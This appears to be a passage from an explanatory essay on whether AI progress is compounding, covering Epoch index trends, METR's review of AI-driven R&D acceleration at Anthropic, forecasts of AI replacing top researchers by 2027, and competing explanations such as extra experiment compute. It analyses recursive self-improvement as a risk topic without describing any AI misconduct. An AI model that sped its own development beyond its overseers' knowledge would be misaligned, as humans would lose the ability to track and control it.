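The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a rough check on whether gains compound. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Extending that trend gives a prediction of 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Epoch AI's newsletter reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month. If the trend had continued, the chance of a score that high would have been about 1 in 20.

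Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and no model had beaten it by the middle of August, when the trend line stood at 164.5. The index then rose to 11.5 points above Fable 5's score with Fable 5.2, five months after Fable 5, which is about twice the earlier pace. But Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about three points either way, and any two releases can fall close together or far apart by chance. It will take several more record scores to show whether the trend has become steeper.

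Even a lasting change in pace would not have to come from self-improvement, because a new technique can speed up progress once without making the next technique easier to find. The index had been rising by only 6 points a year with models that don't reason at length, and the switch to reasoning models more than doubled that pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether straight or accelerating trends better predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

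### Estimates of how much AI speeds up research

More direct evidence comes from METR, which Anthropic invited to review internal data and interview staff, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the review and spoke to about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

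*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year.

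The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, estimated from this that AI is now making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%. The estimate fits METR's numbers if AI's 80% share of the doubling is measured on a multiplicative scale, because 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end.

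Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. That forecast does not depend entirely on compounding, because one of their simplest methods assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, without speeding up, and still gives a date before the end of 2027. Compounding matters more for what would happen after such AI arrives.

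Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger boost to researchers. Better methods are only one source of progress, and more computing power for training is another. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate at which methods improve is proportional to:

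√(labour × experiment compute)

Labour has to become nine times as productive to triple this rate without extra computing power, and four times as productive to double it. Cotra then allows for the easy ideas that the faster research has already used up, and arrives at a boost of very roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate it at about 12 times.

Her allowance for used-up ideas is the factor b from the simple model. Faster research exhausts the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old speed. If the company's models stopped getting better at research today, progress would gradually slow. If progress stayed at double speed for years with no extra growth in staff or computing power, that would be good evidence that the models were still getting better at research.

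### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR's finding is less certain than a single figure makes it look. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

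More computing power could explain part of the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not, but a company also uses computing power to test ideas before a big training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a formula like Cotra's, with slightly different weights:

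software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose software progress has doubled and the company has 2.5 times as much computing power for experiments as it would have had on the old trend. The extra computing power alone multiplies progress by 2.5^0.45, or about 1.5. Labour must supply the remaining factor of 1.32, which requires researchers to be about 1.7 times as productive. On a multiplicative scale, labour accounts for 40% of the doubling. These inputs are invented, but Tadepalli also puts AI's share below 50%.

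He and METR may both be right about the cause, because the company might not have bought the extra computing power if AI had not made its researchers faster. But the difference matters for compounding, because better code from a model costs little to copy, whereas experiments need chips, electricity and money. If each round of improvement requires a larger purchase, r depends on investors and chip factories as well as on the models. By Epoch AI's count, new AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months. It has grown at about that rate since 2024, so the general supply can't explain a change of pace in late 2025 unless Anthropic began to get a larger share or use more of its share for experiments.

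Training on benchmark-like tasks is another possible cause. METR's main measure is an internal version of the Epoch index, so it mostly reflects tasks with clear answers, and developers can buy or generate similar tasks for training.

Progress could compound without any transfer between domains. At its original prices, the invented company Birch gets 50 points for $5 million. Suppose its models get better at writing practice tasks, and the price per point halves with each generation. The same $5 million buys 100 points in the next generation and 200 in the one after, although practice in coding still does nothing for mathematics. Getting better at making training material is enough to speed up progress in every domain where Birch's models can make it. Progress would not speed up in work that neither people nor models can write a reliable grader for.
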